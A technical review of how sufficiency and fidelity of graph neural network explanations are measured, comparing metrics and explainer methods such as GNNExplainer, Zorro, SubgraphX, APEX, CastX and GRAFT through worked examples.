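*Interpretable Hypergraph Learning via Neural Additive Models* uses NTU2012, a dataset of 3D objects, to test a network built to be interpretable, and keeps 20% of the components. Selecting the top features by the network's own attributions gave a loss of 0.232, compared with 0.391 for a gradient-based ranking and 0.766 for a random one. The random result shows that an arbitrary fifth of the features is far from enough.

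### The characterization score

Sufficiency has a counterpart in fidelity-plus, the probability that the original label loses when the tester removes $S$ and keeps everything else. Higher is better, since removing an important subset should hurt. Amara and colleagues combined the two in GraphFramEx, a 2022 framework for evaluating GNN explanations. Zhang and colleagues give the formula for their characterization score:

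$$C = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{Fid}_+} + \dfrac{w_-}{1 - \text{Fid}_-}}$$

The characterization score is a weighted harmonic mean of fidelity-plus and 1 minus fidelity-minus. A harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, so excellent sufficiency cannot make up for poor necessity. The weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ let the tester give one part more influence.

In the three-node example, keeping only "neural" lowers the probability of "machine learning" by 0.20. Removing only "neural" lowers it by the same amount, because "network" has the same effect on the prediction. With equal weights, $C$ is 0.31. For the two words together, fidelity-minus is 0 and fidelity-plus is 0.44, so $C$ is 0.61. No subset can score higher, because the probability of "machine learning" is still 0.38 when the input is all zeros. If the tester uses labels instead of probabilities, $C$ is 0 for "neural" alone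 and 1 for both words.

Adding "gene" to the two words leaves $C$ at 0.61 because the word is absent, so zero filling does not change its value. The score therefore does not penalise this kind of padding. Azzolin and colleagues prove that several common necessity scores have a similar weakness.

### Sparsity and curves over K

Since most scores do not penalise size, testers report it separately as sparsity, the share of the input that the explanation leaves out:

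$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{|S|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of elements that could have been in the subset. A sufficiency score without a size means little, because a method can usually improve it just by keeping more. The size and the score must also refer to the same subset. Dutta, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Interpretations of Protein Language Model Representations via Differentiable Graph Partitioning*, define sparsity as the share of edges with a mask value below 0.5, but compute label agreement on a fixed share of the highest-ranked edges. Those two subsets coincide only if that share happens to match the number of edges at or above 0.5.

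The simplest fair way to compare methods is to give them all the same budget, but the result then depends on the budget. Suppose method A ranks the words in the three-node example "neural", "network", "gene", and method B ranks them "gene", "neural", "network". Their probability-based fidelity-minus is as follows.

| K | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

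The methods tie at $K = 3$, and also at $K = 2$ if the tester looks only at labels, since "neural" is enough to keep the label. Only the whole curve shows that A ranks the useful words first. Such curves do not always fall steadily, because keeping a word that counts against the label can raise the loss.

Feng and colleagues compare methods at a range of matched sparsity levels. Some of these methods rank edges and others rank nodes, so they first convert edges to nodes by taking the endpoints of the highest-scoring edges. Without a common unit, "80% sparse" could describe subsets of very different sizes. Percentages can also make a large subset sound small. On Cora, a 20% budget is 287 words, whereas Sahoo and Mishra keep 20.

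Choosing the explanation size after seeing the scores makes a comparison less fair. Azzolin and colleagues compute their combined faithfulness score for the top 30%, 60% and 90% of the edges and report the best of the three, so the scores of two models in the same table may come from explanations of different sizes.

Testers sometimes reduce a curve to the area under it. *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Saha and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) does this for explanations of a whole class, which consist of $K$ typical patterns called motifs. Motifs are added in the order that raises coverage most, where coverage is the share of the class's graphs that lie close to at least one motif in the model's internal representation. The score is the average coverage over the $K$ steps. If three motifs bring coverage to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the score is 0.6. Adding three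 redundant motifs, which leave coverage at 0.9, raises the score to 0.75. Areas are therefore comparable only over the same range of $K$, and even then they don't show the shape of the curve.

### Conflicting names

Papers use the same names for different scores, sometimes with the direction reversed. In the usual naming, which Feng and colleagues follow, fidelity-minus measures sufficiency, and lower scores are better.

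Dutta and colleagues use "Fidelity+" for sufficiency, measured as label agreement, and "Fidelity−" for the share of labels that change when the tester removes the top edges. They report a "Fidelity−" close to zero for their enzyme classification GNN, which means that removing the top edges hardly ever changes the label. They attribute this to redundancy in the model. Under the usual naming, a "Fidelity−" close to zero would instead mean that the explanations preserve the prediction almost perfectly.

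Zhang and colleagues define the two scores inconsistently. They first introduce fidelity-plus as the change from removing important elements, then describe it as how well the important subgraph preserves the prediction. Their formulas swap the usual definitions, so fidelity-plus becomes the share of labels that change when only that subgraph remains. With these formulas, a perfect explanation would get a characterization score of 0 and the worst possible one would get 1. The paper's main results use a different score, so the error probably had little effect on them, but anyone who copied the formulas would rank explanations backwards.

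In Sahoo and Mishra's *GRAFT*, a higher "Fid-" is better. Scores called "sufficiency" also differ in whether higher or lower is better. The sufficiency score at a budget is perfect at 0. The basic score of Azzolin and colleagues is also perfect at 0, but they usually report a rescaled version in which higher is better.

Saha and Bandyopadhyay use "sufficiency risk" for another quantity, which is how much the model's class score still varies among graphs in a class after each graph is assigned to a motif and compared only with others assigned to the same one. If two graphs share a motif and score 0.8 and 1.0, each is 0.1 from their mean, and the risk is 0.1² = 0.01. This method doesn't remove or fill in any input, so the risk is not comparable with the scores above.

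### A general definition

Azzolin and colleagues bring most of the common scores under one formula. In the notation used here, it is

$$\text{Suf}_{d,q}(S) = \mathbb{E}_{X' \sim q}\big[d(P(X), P(X'))\big]$$

$P(X)$ is the model's list of class probabilities for the input $X$. The distribution $q$ generates altered inputs $X'$ that all contain the subset $S$. The score, $\text{Suf}$, is the average divergence $d$ between $P(X)$ and $P(X')$, so it is 0 when the prediction is perfectly preserved. The rescaled score, $\exp(-\text{Suf})$, is 1 in that case.

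Each of the usual scores corresponds to a choice of $d$ and $q$. So does RDT-fidelity, although Azzolin and colleagues do not include it in their list.

| Score | Divergence $d$ | Altered inputs drawn from $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithfulness | KL divergence | Features outside the subset set to zero |
| Fidelity-minus | Absolute change in $p_c$ | Features outside set to zero, edges outside deleted |
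| Robust fidelity-minus | Absolute change in $p_c$ | Random part of the edges outside deleted |
| Probability of sufficiency | 1 if the label changes, otherwise 0 | Elements multiplied by relevance scores |
| RDT-fidelity | 1 if the label changes, otherwise 0 | Random values outside the subset |

For the last two rows, the published score is 1 minus Suf. (The table in the paper by Azzolin and colleagues gives the probability of sufficiency a divergence of 1 when the prediction stays the same, but their text describes it as counting changes. Only the second reading fits the definition, because a divergence must be 0 when the prediction stays the same.) Unfaithfulness also requires the exponential. Since its $q$ generates a single altered input, it is exactly 1 minus the rescaled Suf.

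The two choices interact. For the subset "neural" in the three-node example, two divergences and two filling rules give four different results.

| Filling rule | Label changes | Absolute change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0 | 0.20 |
| Random, equal odds, one draw per word | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Under zero filling, the label-based score makes "neural" look better than the probability-based score does. Under random filling, it makes it look worse.

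### Why the scores are not interchangeable

Azzolin and colleagues prove that changing the filling rule can move a score across its whole range. If every altered input that $q$ can generate leaves the output unchanged, the explanation has a perfect score of 0. But an altered input that $q$ never generates may still contain the explanation and receive a very different output. If a new distribution $q'$ generates only that input, the score under $q'$ equals the change in output for that input.

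In the three-node example, $q$ can set "gene" to 0 and $q'$ can set it to 1. If a tester keeps "neural" and "network" and sets "gene" to 1 in a fraction $r$ of the fillings, the label-based score is $r$, so the tester can get any score from best to worst. The probability-based score varies less, from 0 to 0.44, because this model never gives the opposite label a probability of 1.

The proof works only if each distribution covers finitely many altered inputs and some input contains the explanation but gets a different prediction. The first condition holds for the standard metrics, which only remove parts of a finite graph. The second often holds in practice, according to Azzolin and colleagues.

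The proof does not establish how often two metrics in actual use disagree, because it allows $q'$ to be the worst possible choice. Azzolin and colleagues reply that the standard metrics already resemble this construction. Zeroing features, deleting all the outside edges and deleting some of them produce sets of altered inputs that hardly overlap, so an explanation that does well on one set may not do well on another.

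Changing $d$ while keeping $q$ fixed usually matters less. Two divergences that compare full lists of probabilities agree on which explanations are perfect, because each is 0 only when the lists are identical. Known inequalities also limit how much they can differ. For instance, Pinsker's inequality implies that no class probability can change by more than $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. For "neural" with zero filling, that limit is 0.21, and the actual change is 0.20. These guarantees do not cover scores based only on the label or its probability, as the example with three research topics showed.

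### The ranking on Motif2

Azzolin and colleagues tested the effect of $q$ using Motif2, a synthetic dataset of 24,000 graphs. Each graph consists of a base, such as a ladder or a wheel, joined to a motif that determines which of three classes the graph belongs to. A second test set has the same motifs on a kind of base that does not occur in training. LECI, GSAT and CIGA are GNNs that select a subgraph and output it as the explanation of their prediction.

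Azzolin and colleagues generated eight altered graphs for each explanation, measured the change in the class probabilities, and rescaled the result so that higher is better. The two distributions are the filling rules described earlier, with replacement parts taken from the same test set. The table gives the average over five training runs and the spread between them.

| Test graphs | Model | Replace and remove | Remove only |
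|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar bases | LECI | 81 ± 3 | 82 ± 3 |
| | GSAT | 78 ± 1 | 84 ± 2 |
| | CIGA | 65 ± 7 | 73 ± 6 |
| New bases | LECI | 83 ± 6 | 88 ± 6 |
| | GSAT | 76 ± 2 | 79 ± 3 |
| | CIGA | 85 ± 9 | 86 ± 3 |

On new bases, as on familiar ones, the leading method differs between columns, with CIGA ahead in the first and LECI in the second. These gaps are also no larger than the spread between runs.

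In the first column, CIGA rises by a much larger 20 points, from last place on familiar bases to first on new ones. However, this comparison changes both the graphs the models have to explain and the source of the replacement parts, so the choice of $q$ may not be the only cause.

The scores show the effect of the test more clearly than the ranks do. Azzolin and colleagues repeated the experiment on two further datasets, Motif-Size and CMNIST. Across all three datasets, each of the 18 pairs of results has a higher score when the tester only removes edges. The largest difference is 15 points, for CIGA on Motif-Size. A developer can therefore get a better sufficiency score by choosing this milder test. On Motif-Size and CMNIST, the order of the models was the same under both tests.

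The score measures how little the output changes, so a high score does not mean that the model is right, either. A model that gave every graph the same output would score 100 with any explanation. On the Motif2 graphs with new bases, CIGA and LECI have similar sufficiency scores, although CIGA classified only 46% of the graphs correctly, compared with 85% for LECI.

### What a report must disclose

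To interpret a score, a reader needs to know the divergence as well as the filling rule, as Azzolin and colleagues point out. They also note that their scores are not calibrated, so 0.5 on one metric does not correspond to 0.5 on another. The name of a metric rarely settles all of this. For a sufficiency score, a reader needs at least the following:

- what the tester did to the features, nodes and edges outside the subset, including the distribution of any random values and the number of draws
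- whether the score compares labels, one probability or all of them, whether it takes absolute values, and whether higher or lower is better
- the size of the subset, the unit it counts, and how the tester turned a soft mask into a subset
- which inputs the tester used, and in particular whether wrong predictions were among them
- the scores of an empty subset and of a random subset of the same size

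Azzolin and colleagues do not recommend one setting for every purpose. The strictest $q$ allows any change outside the explanation, including new nodes and edges, while the loosest allows only removal. The strictest $d$ counts any change in the class probabilities, while the loosest counts only a change of label. An explanation that is perfect under a strict choice is also perfect under a looser one. But a good, imperfect score under a strict choice may be lower under a looser one, as in Zorro's results on CiteSeer, where zeros gave a lower score than random values.

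Azzolin and colleagues suggest strict settings when the stakes are high or someone may manipulate the input, and looser settings when only small changes are likely. For example, a lender whose applicants can add entries to their own records learns little from a test that only deletes entries.

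## Selecting features for a single prediction

Testing every subset of features is infeasible because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. That is 8 for the three words in the earlier example, but about $10^{431}$ for Cora's 1,433 words. Selecting nodes as well multiplies the number of combinations. The median computation graph among the 300 Cora papers that Funke and colleagues sampled has 19 nodes, so each subset of words can be combined with $2^{19}$, or about 524,000, subsets of nodes.

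Even a small budget leaves too many subsets to test. There are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ ways to choose 7 words from 1,433. With 100 random fillings for each, a computer that ran the model a million times a second would need nearly 8 million years. Funke and colleagues note that maximising RDT-fidelity is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is both exact and fast on every large input. Practical methods therefore test only a small fraction of the subsets, or replace the keep-or-drop choice with something easier to optimise.

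### GNNExplainer

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues published in 2019, gives every edge and every feature a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains neural networks. Its objective is the mutual information between the label and the retained input, meaning how much the retained input reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$MI\big(Y, (G_S, X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H\big(Y \mid G = G_S, X = X_S\big)$$

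$G_S$ is the retained part of the graph and $X_S$ is the retained features. $H$ is entropy, which is 0 when the model gives one label probability 1 and highest when all labels are equally likely. $H(Y)$ doesn't depend on the subset, so maximising the mutual information means finding the subset that gives the least uncertain prediction.

As written, this objective favours subsets that make the model certain of any label, not just the original one. In the three-node example, keeping only "neural" gives "machine learning" a probability of 0.62, and keeping nothing gives it 0.38. The two predictions have the same entropy, although their most likely labels differ. For users who want to know why the model predicted a particular label, Ying and colleagues replace the entropy with $-\log P(\hat{y} \mid G_S, X_S)$, where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted label, and they optimise this version in practice.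 Its value is 0.47 for "neural" and 0.97 for the empty subset, so minimising it favours "neural".

The procedure has four parts.

1. **Edge mask.** Each edge in the computation graph has a learned number, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. The edge carries its messages at that strength.
2. **Feature mask.** Each feature has a weight that mixes its true value with one drawn at random from the data, in the same way as the formula for RDT-fidelity does. Ying and colleagues avoid zeros here because a feature whose true value is close to zero would seem unimportant however much the model relied on it.
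3. **Penalties.** The optimiser adds the sum of the weights to the loss, so that large explanations cost more. It also adds the entropy of each weight, which is lowest at 0 and 1 and so discourages values in between.
4. **Threshold.** After 100 to 300 rounds of gradient descent, the method removes the edges with low weights. It raises the threshold as far as it can without making the subgraph smaller than a chosen size, and keeps the connected piece that contains the target node. On real datasets, Ying and colleagues set this size to 10 and the limit on features to 5.

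The justification for replacing a choice among subgraphs with a table of weights assumes that the loss is convex, which it isn't for a neural network. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the optimiser often finds good solutions anyway. They judged the solutions on synthetic graphs by comparing the edge weights with patterns they had planted to determine the labels. GNNExplainer beat the alternatives by 17.1% on average. They didn't run the model on the thresholded subset for this comparison, so it doesn't establish whether the subset a user sees is sufficient.

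### What the threshold can lose

The optimiser tunes a soft mask as a whole, and a hard mask made from it can behave quite differently. Take the three-node example with zero filling and a size penalty of 0.3 times the sum of the weights. The loss depends only on the combined weight of "neural" and "network", and is lowest when that comes to 1.35. So weights of 0.67 and 0.67 are exactly as good as weights of 1 and 0.35, and either pair gives the original label a probability of 0.70. With a threshold of 0.7, the uneven pair becomes the subset "neural", which passes the test. The even pair becomes the empty subset, which fails. (The entropy penalty would favour the uneven pair, if it were strong enough.)

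The gap can grow with more words. Suppose a model adds 0.02 to its score for each of 100 words, subtracts 0.5, and keeps its label when the result is positive. Giving every word a weight of 0.3 produces a score of 0.1, so the model keeps its label. Keeping any five of the words at full strength and removing the rest produces −0.4, so the label changes.

A low weight also hides less information about a word than it seems to. Under random filling, a word with a weight of 0.3 enters the model as 0.3 or 1 if the paper contains it, and as 0 or 0.7 if not. All four values are different, so the input still reveals whether the word is there. A fixed model may be unable to use this information, but the optimiser adjusts the weights to suit that model.

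Funke and colleagues ran GNNExplainer with its default settings and obtained masks that were hardly selective. They measured the size of a mask by scaling its weights to add up to 1 and taking the entropy, which is $\ln k$ for a mask that keeps $k$ elements equally. On Cora, the feature masks had an average entropy of 7.27, which matches the maximum of $\ln 1433$ for the dataset's 1433 words. The results on CiteSeer and PubMed were just as close to the maximum. The masks therefore spread their weight almost evenly over the whole vocabulary, so a threshold has to separate words by very small differences in weight.

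The effect of thresholding varies. With APPNP, another type of GNN, on CiteSeer, the soft mask preserved the label for 93% of nodes under zero filling. Keeping the top half of each mask at full strength preserved it for 86%, and keeping the top 30% for 79%. With a GCN on PubMed, the figures were 60%, 84% and 66%, so both hard masks did better than the soft one. These conversions also thresholded the node masks, so the changes aren't due to the features alone. And 30% of CiteSeer's vocabulary is still about 1,100 words, so we can't tell from these results what would happen with the five features that Ying and colleagues had in mind.

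### Zorro

Zorro, by Funke and colleagues, uses hard masks from the start. It builds a set of nodes $V_s$ and a set of features $F_s$ one element at a time, and scores each candidate by RDT-fidelity, which it estimates from 100 random fillings of the unselected values.

1. **Begin with nothing.** Both sets are empty. The candidates are all the nodes in the computation graph and all the features.
2. **Rank the nodes.** For each node, keep all of its features at their true values, fill every other node at random, and record how often the label survives.
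3. **Rank the features.** For each feature, keep its true value at every node, fill everything else at random, and record the same thing.
4. **Add the best element.** Whichever node or feature scored highest in the two rankings goes in.
5. **Shortlist.** Take the 10 highest-ranked nodes and the 10 highest-ranked features that are not yet in the explanation.
6. **Try each one.** Add it to the current sets, measure the RDT-fidelity, and put it back. Then add the one that did best for good. If the best node and the best feature tie, the feature goes in.
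7. **Repeat steps 5 and 6** until RDT-fidelity exceeds the target, which is 0.85 or 0.98 in the main experiments.

Steps 2 and 3 are indirect because nodes cannot be usefully scored without features. The explanation consists of the table entries where a chosen node meets a chosen feature, so a node without any features would retain no entries, and every node would get the same score. Testing every pair of one node and one feature would work, but a typical Cora paper has 19 × 1,433 = 27,227 such pairs, compared with 1,452 single nodes and features.

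Ranking still takes most of the computation. For that paper, it takes 145,200 runs of the model, while each later addition takes at most 2,000. Without the shortlist, each addition would take about as many runs as the ranking. Funke and colleagues also tried evaluating all remaining elements at every step, but the results were no better and sometimes worse.

In the three-node example, with equal odds and one draw per word, "gene" alone preserves the label more often than either of the other words alone. Once all three nodes are selected, Zorro would add "gene" first and stop after adding "neural" or "network". None of the papers contains "gene", so an explanation from Zorro can include absent words, which a user should know before reading it as a list of topics.

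Converting the reported entropies back into numbers of elements gives the following typical sizes.

| Dataset and model | Features, target 0.85 | Nodes, target 0.85 | Features, target 0.98 | Nodes, target 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 7 | 4 | 15 | 5 |
| Cora, GIN | 33 | 7 | 77 | 9 |
| PubMed, GCN | 5 | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Amazon Computers, GCN | 276 | 116 | 305 | 119 |

On the citation datasets, the sufficient subset for a GCN's prediction usually contains few enough words for a person to read. The GIN needs about five times as many on the same Cora papers, so the size of the subset depends on the model as well as the data. On Amazon Computers, a dense graph of products where the median computation graph has 708 nodes, the explanation includes more than a third of the 767 features. With APPNP it includes about 570, so the subset is sufficient but not very useful as an explanation.

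On Cora with a GCN, lowering the target to 0.5 shrinks the explanation to about three words in two papers. Those words preserved the label for 95% of nodes when the other features were filled with zeros, but in only 57% of random fillings. Trying several targets takes almost no extra computation, because Zorro records the score after each addition and a user can cut the list at any point.

Funke and colleagues measured running times on a synthetic graph with a three-layer GCN.

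| Method | Seconds per node |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.01 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.30 |
| Zorro, target 0.85 | 7.06 |
| Zorro, target 0.98 | 15.26 |
| PGM-Explainer | 31.57 |
| SubgraphX | 4,895 |

Each node in that graph has only 10 features, so the ranking in step 3 takes far less computation than it would on Cora. The size of the whole graph doesn't affect the time, because Zorro uses only the computation graph.

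### Why greedy search can miss the smallest subset

At each step, Zorro adds the element that helps most at that point. This fails when two elements are useful only together. Suppose a paper contains the words A, B, C, D and E. The model predicts the paper's label whenever A and B are both present or both absent, and also whenever C, D and E are all present. If each unselected word is equally likely to be present or absent, the label stays the same with the following probabilities.

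| Words kept | Probability that the label survives |
|---|---|
| none | 0.56 |
| A | 0.56 |
| C | 0.63 |
| C, D | 0.75 |
| C, D, E | 1 |
| A, B | 1 |

Features A and B are sufficient together, but neither helps without the other, so greedy search starts with C, D or E and ends up selecting all three. Zorro also never removes an element, so one that was useful early on stays in even if later additions make it redundant.

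Funke and colleagues had a version of this problem. In some cases no single addition raised the score, so a search that looks only one step ahead had no basis for choosing the next element. They give this as their reason for keeping the original ranking throughout. That ranking scores each feature with all the nodes present and each node with all its features, so an element that helps only in combination with others has a better chance of scoring well. This solves only part of the problem, because features are still ranked one at a time, and A and B in the example would remain at the bottom.

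Zorro therefore guarantees that the subset it selects is sufficient, but not that it is the smallest sufficient subset. The search always reaches its target because, in the worst case, it adds everything and so restores the original input.

### Searching connected subgraphs

Restricting the candidates also reduces the search. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which considers only connected groups of nodes, on the grounds that people find scattered nodes hard to understand. It starts from the whole graph and removes one node at a time until the remainder is small enough. It repeats this process 20 times, guided by Monte Carlo tree search, which favours removals that have scored well so far or that it has rarely tried. At each step it considers only 12 nodes for removal, chosen by their number of neighbours.

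SubgraphX scores a subgraph by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here it is the average amount the subgraph adds to the predicted probability when combined with each possible set of nearby nodes, with the features of all left-out nodes set to zero. In the three-node example, two of the nodes raise the probability of "machine learning" from 0.38 to 0.70 when the third is zeroed out and from 0.54 to 0.82 when it is present, for an average gain of 0.30. Because this average mixes the gain with nothing else present, which reflects sufficiency, with the gain with everything else present, which reflects necessity, a high Shapley value does not establish either one.

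Yuan and colleagues evaluated SubgraphX by removing the subgraph and measuring how much the prediction changed, which tests necessity. Funke and colleagues measured sufficiency on their synthetic graph, where SubgraphX had an RDT-fidelity of 0.82, compared with 0.63 for GNNExplainer, 0.91 for Zorro at the lower target and 0.55 for the empty explanation. SubgraphX also requires the selected nodes to be connected, so if a molecule's label depends on two nitro groups at opposite ends, it can return both only by including a chain of atoms between them. On molecules with about 25 atoms, SubgraphX took 78 seconds per explanation, compared with 16 for GNNExplainer.

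Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, use the same kind of tree search but reward subgraphs directly for being both sufficient and necessary. Their fidelity score is a harmonic mean of the two, as in the characterization score. Users can also give weight to subgraphs that contain familiar patterns, or that stay similar when the input graph changes slightly. On MUTAG, the method achieved higher fidelity than SubgraphX at every size limit. On BA-2Motif, a synthetic dataset, it did so only at the larger limits, and on a protein dataset Verma and colleagues describe the advantage as only suggestive. Some advantage is to be expected, since their method searches for subgraphs with a high fidelity score and SubgraphX doesn't. The score also combines sufficiency and necessity, so it doesn't show how much of the gain was in sufficiency.

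### Exact attribution

An attribution method doesn't search subsets at all. It gives each feature a score for its share of the prediction, and the tester keeps the features or nodes with the highest scores. APEX, the 2026 method of Feng and colleagues, uses Aumann–Shapley attribution, which extends the Shapley value to inputs that can change gradually:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \tau (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\tau$$

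$X'$ is a baseline input, set to all zeros in the experiments, and $f$ is the model's score for the predicted class before conversion to a probability. As $\tau$ goes from 0 to 1, every feature moves steadily from its baseline to its true value. The integral averages how sensitive the score is to feature $i$ along the way, and the factor in front multiplies this average by how far the feature moved. The attributions of all features add up to $f(X) - f(X')$.

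In the three-node example, "neural" and "network" get 1 each and "gene" gets 0. These sum to 2, the difference between the scores of 1.5 and −0.5. "Gene" gets 0 because its value is 0 in both the input and the baseline. With an all-zero baseline, this method cannot select an absent word, even if the prediction depends on its absence.

For an ordinary GNN the integral has no usable formula, so the usual approach, Integrated Gradients, approximates it by evaluating the gradient at many points. Feng and colleagues designed a GNN, PolyGIN, for which a few points are enough. Its only nonlinear step is $z + \theta z^2$, so each block of the network at most doubles the degree of the polynomial it computes. After four blocks, the polynomial has degree at most 16 and its gradient has degree at most 15. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule, integrates any polynomial of degree up to 15 exactly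 with 8 points. Restricting the network in this way lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on four of five datasets, and on the fifth PolyGIN was slightly more accurate than a standard GIN.

To test sufficiency, Feng and colleagues added up the feature scores within each node, kept the highest-scoring nodes and shuffled the features of the others. APEX had lower fidelity-minus than GNNExplainer, Integrated Gradients and three other methods. But when all the methods ran on the same PolyGIN models, Integrated Gradients with 50 points was almost as good as the exact calculation. The other explainers did not improve much when applied to PolyGIN, and some got worse. So most of the gain in sufficiency seems to come from the type of attribution, while exactness mainly saves computation.

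Feng and colleagues rank nodes by signed scores, so nodes that count against the label come last. Leaving out these nodes can raise the label's probability above its original value, which is an improvement under their fidelity-minus metric. The ranking also treats each node separately, so two nodes that carry the same information may both rank near the top and take up two places in the subset when one would have been enough.

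### Testing edges for statistical significance

A different weakness is that the effect of removing an edge from one graph may be a quirk of that graph. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) addresses this by creating variants of the input, with a few edges added and removed at random, and judging each edge by its average effect across them. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, deletes edges one at a time. Its reward is higher when a deletion has little effect on average, when that effect is consistent across the variants, and when the remaining subgraph still gets the right label.

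The method then runs a permutation test on each edge. It scores every variant with the edge and without it, and takes the difference between the two average scores. It then shuffles all the scores into two random groups many times and counts how often the difference between the groups' averages is at least as large as the original difference. If this happens in less than 10% of the shuffles, the edge stays in the explanation.

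The table below gives the share of graphs that retained their predicted label with 20% of the edges kept. CiRLExplainer is another method based on reinforcement learning, and the third row is a version of CastX that uses the original graph instead of the group.

| Method | Mutagenicity | REDDIT-5K | Visual Genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| CiRLExplainer | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
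| CastX, single graph | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| CastX | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, a fifth of the bonds is nearly always enough to preserve the prediction. On REDDIT-5K, a dataset of online discussions, the same share of edges is not enough for about half of the graphs, even with the best method in the comparison. Using a group of variants adds two to four percentage points, much less than the gap to GNNExplainer on the first two datasets.

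The significance test removes one edge at a time and leaves the others in place, so it measures necessity, and two edges that can substitute for each other may both fail. The shuffling also does not account for which scores belong to the same variant. Suppose ten variants have scores spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.9, and removing an edge lowers every score by 0.05. The drop is consistent but small compared with the differences between variants, so about 40% of the shuffles produce a difference at least as large, and the test discards the edge. Yu and colleagues do not report label agreement for CastX without the test, so the test's contribution to sufficiency is unknown.

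### Which methods select node features

Most of these methods explain a prediction by pointing to part of the graph, and leave the features of the retained nodes whole.

| Method | What it selects | Are node features selected? |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Edges and feature columns | Yes, with a soft mask |
| Zorro | Nodes and feature columns | Yes, with a hard mask |
| APEX | Nodes, ranked by summed feature scores | Scored, but not tested as a subset |
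| SubgraphX | Connected groups of nodes | No |
| Verma and colleagues | Connected groups of nodes | No |
| CastX | Edges | No |

PGM-Explainer also selects only structure, in this case nodes. This is hardly a limitation for molecules, where a node's features may encode little more than its element, but it is a serious one for citation graphs. An explanation that keeps 4 of 19 papers still contains 1,433 word features for each of them and doesn't show which words the model used.

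The 2026 results therefore provide little evidence about whether small sets of node features are sufficient. APEX computes a score for every word in every paper, but Feng and colleagues tested only whole nodes. To get a short list of words for one prediction and a measured probability that those words preserve the label, a user still has to run Zorro, or apply a hard cutoff to feature scores and run the test on the words that remain.

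## Selecting features for a whole class

An auditor usually wants to know how a model treats a whole class, and a list of words that preserves one paper's label doesn't show this. Sahoo and Mishra give the example of a citation classifier that relies on authors' names. A name is easy to overlook in an explanation of one paper but would stand out near the top of a ranked list for the class.

Most methods that explain whole classes describe graph structure. In *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a GNN together with a set of typical subgraphs for each class, and checked the subgraphs by masking them. They applied the same check to two earlier models that learn typical patterns for each class, and concluded that those patterns did not explain the classes. *Learning to Rank Features to Enhance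 Graph Neural Networks for Graph Classification* works with features instead. It merges feature rankings for single graphs into one global ranking, but uses that ranking to choose the inputs of a new model.

Sahoo and Mishra's GRAFT ranks the node features that matter for each class of a trained GNN. They slightly overstate its novelty in presenting it as the first class-level method to work with input features. *GNNXEMPLAR* (Armgaan, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for groups of similar nodes, and these rules can refer to node features as well as links, though they don't rank the features.

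### Integrated gradients

GRAFT scores features with integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017). An ordinary gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the feature's value is 2, a small change doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero, even though setting the feature to 0 would reduce the output to 0.

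Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the true input. This is the Aumann–Shapley attribution that APEX computes exactly, with a sum in place of the integral. With a baseline of all zeros, the score of feature $i$ for class $c$ is

$$IG_i(x) \approx \frac{x_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f_c\big(\tfrac{k}{m}x\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f_c$ is the model's score for the class before conversion to a probability and $m$ is the number of steps. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and the feature gets 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in the output. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough, and Sahoo and Mishra use 50.

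Sundararajan and colleagues justify integrated gradients with axioms. They prove, for instance, that among methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input, only the one that uses a straight path always gives equal scores to features that play the same role and have the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the type of method and the path in advance, so they don't show that integrated gradients is the only reasonable choice.

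The axioms also don't guarantee that the top features are sufficient. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, whose values are 1 and 3. Along the path from zero, the feature that ends at 1 is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Yet keeping only that feature and setting the other to zero reduces the output to 0.

### From single nodes to a class list

GRAFT builds the list for a class in four steps.

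1. Choose 10 nodes of the class as exemplars. The method begins with the node whose internal representation (its list of numbers just before the final layer) is closest to the class average. It then repeatedly adds the node that is farthest from its nearest exemplar.
2. Compute the integrated gradients of each exemplar's features.
3. Drop the signs and average each feature's scores over the 10 exemplars.
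4. Keep the 20 features with the highest averages.

On Cora this takes 70 exemplars and about 28 seconds on one processor core, which is much cheaper than running Zorro on every paper.

Dropping the signs in step 3 mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it. Suppose one of the papers in the three-node example contained "gene". If all three papers' features move along the path, "neural" and "network" each score 1 and "gene" scores −0.67. Without signs, "gene" looks two-thirds as important to "machine learning" as "neural" does, and a reader could take it for a typical word of the class. Feng and colleagues keep the signs for this reason. (Sahoo and Mishra also state that the averaged scores add up to the gap between the model's output for the exemplars and for an all-zero input, but without signs this holds only if no feature counts against the class.)

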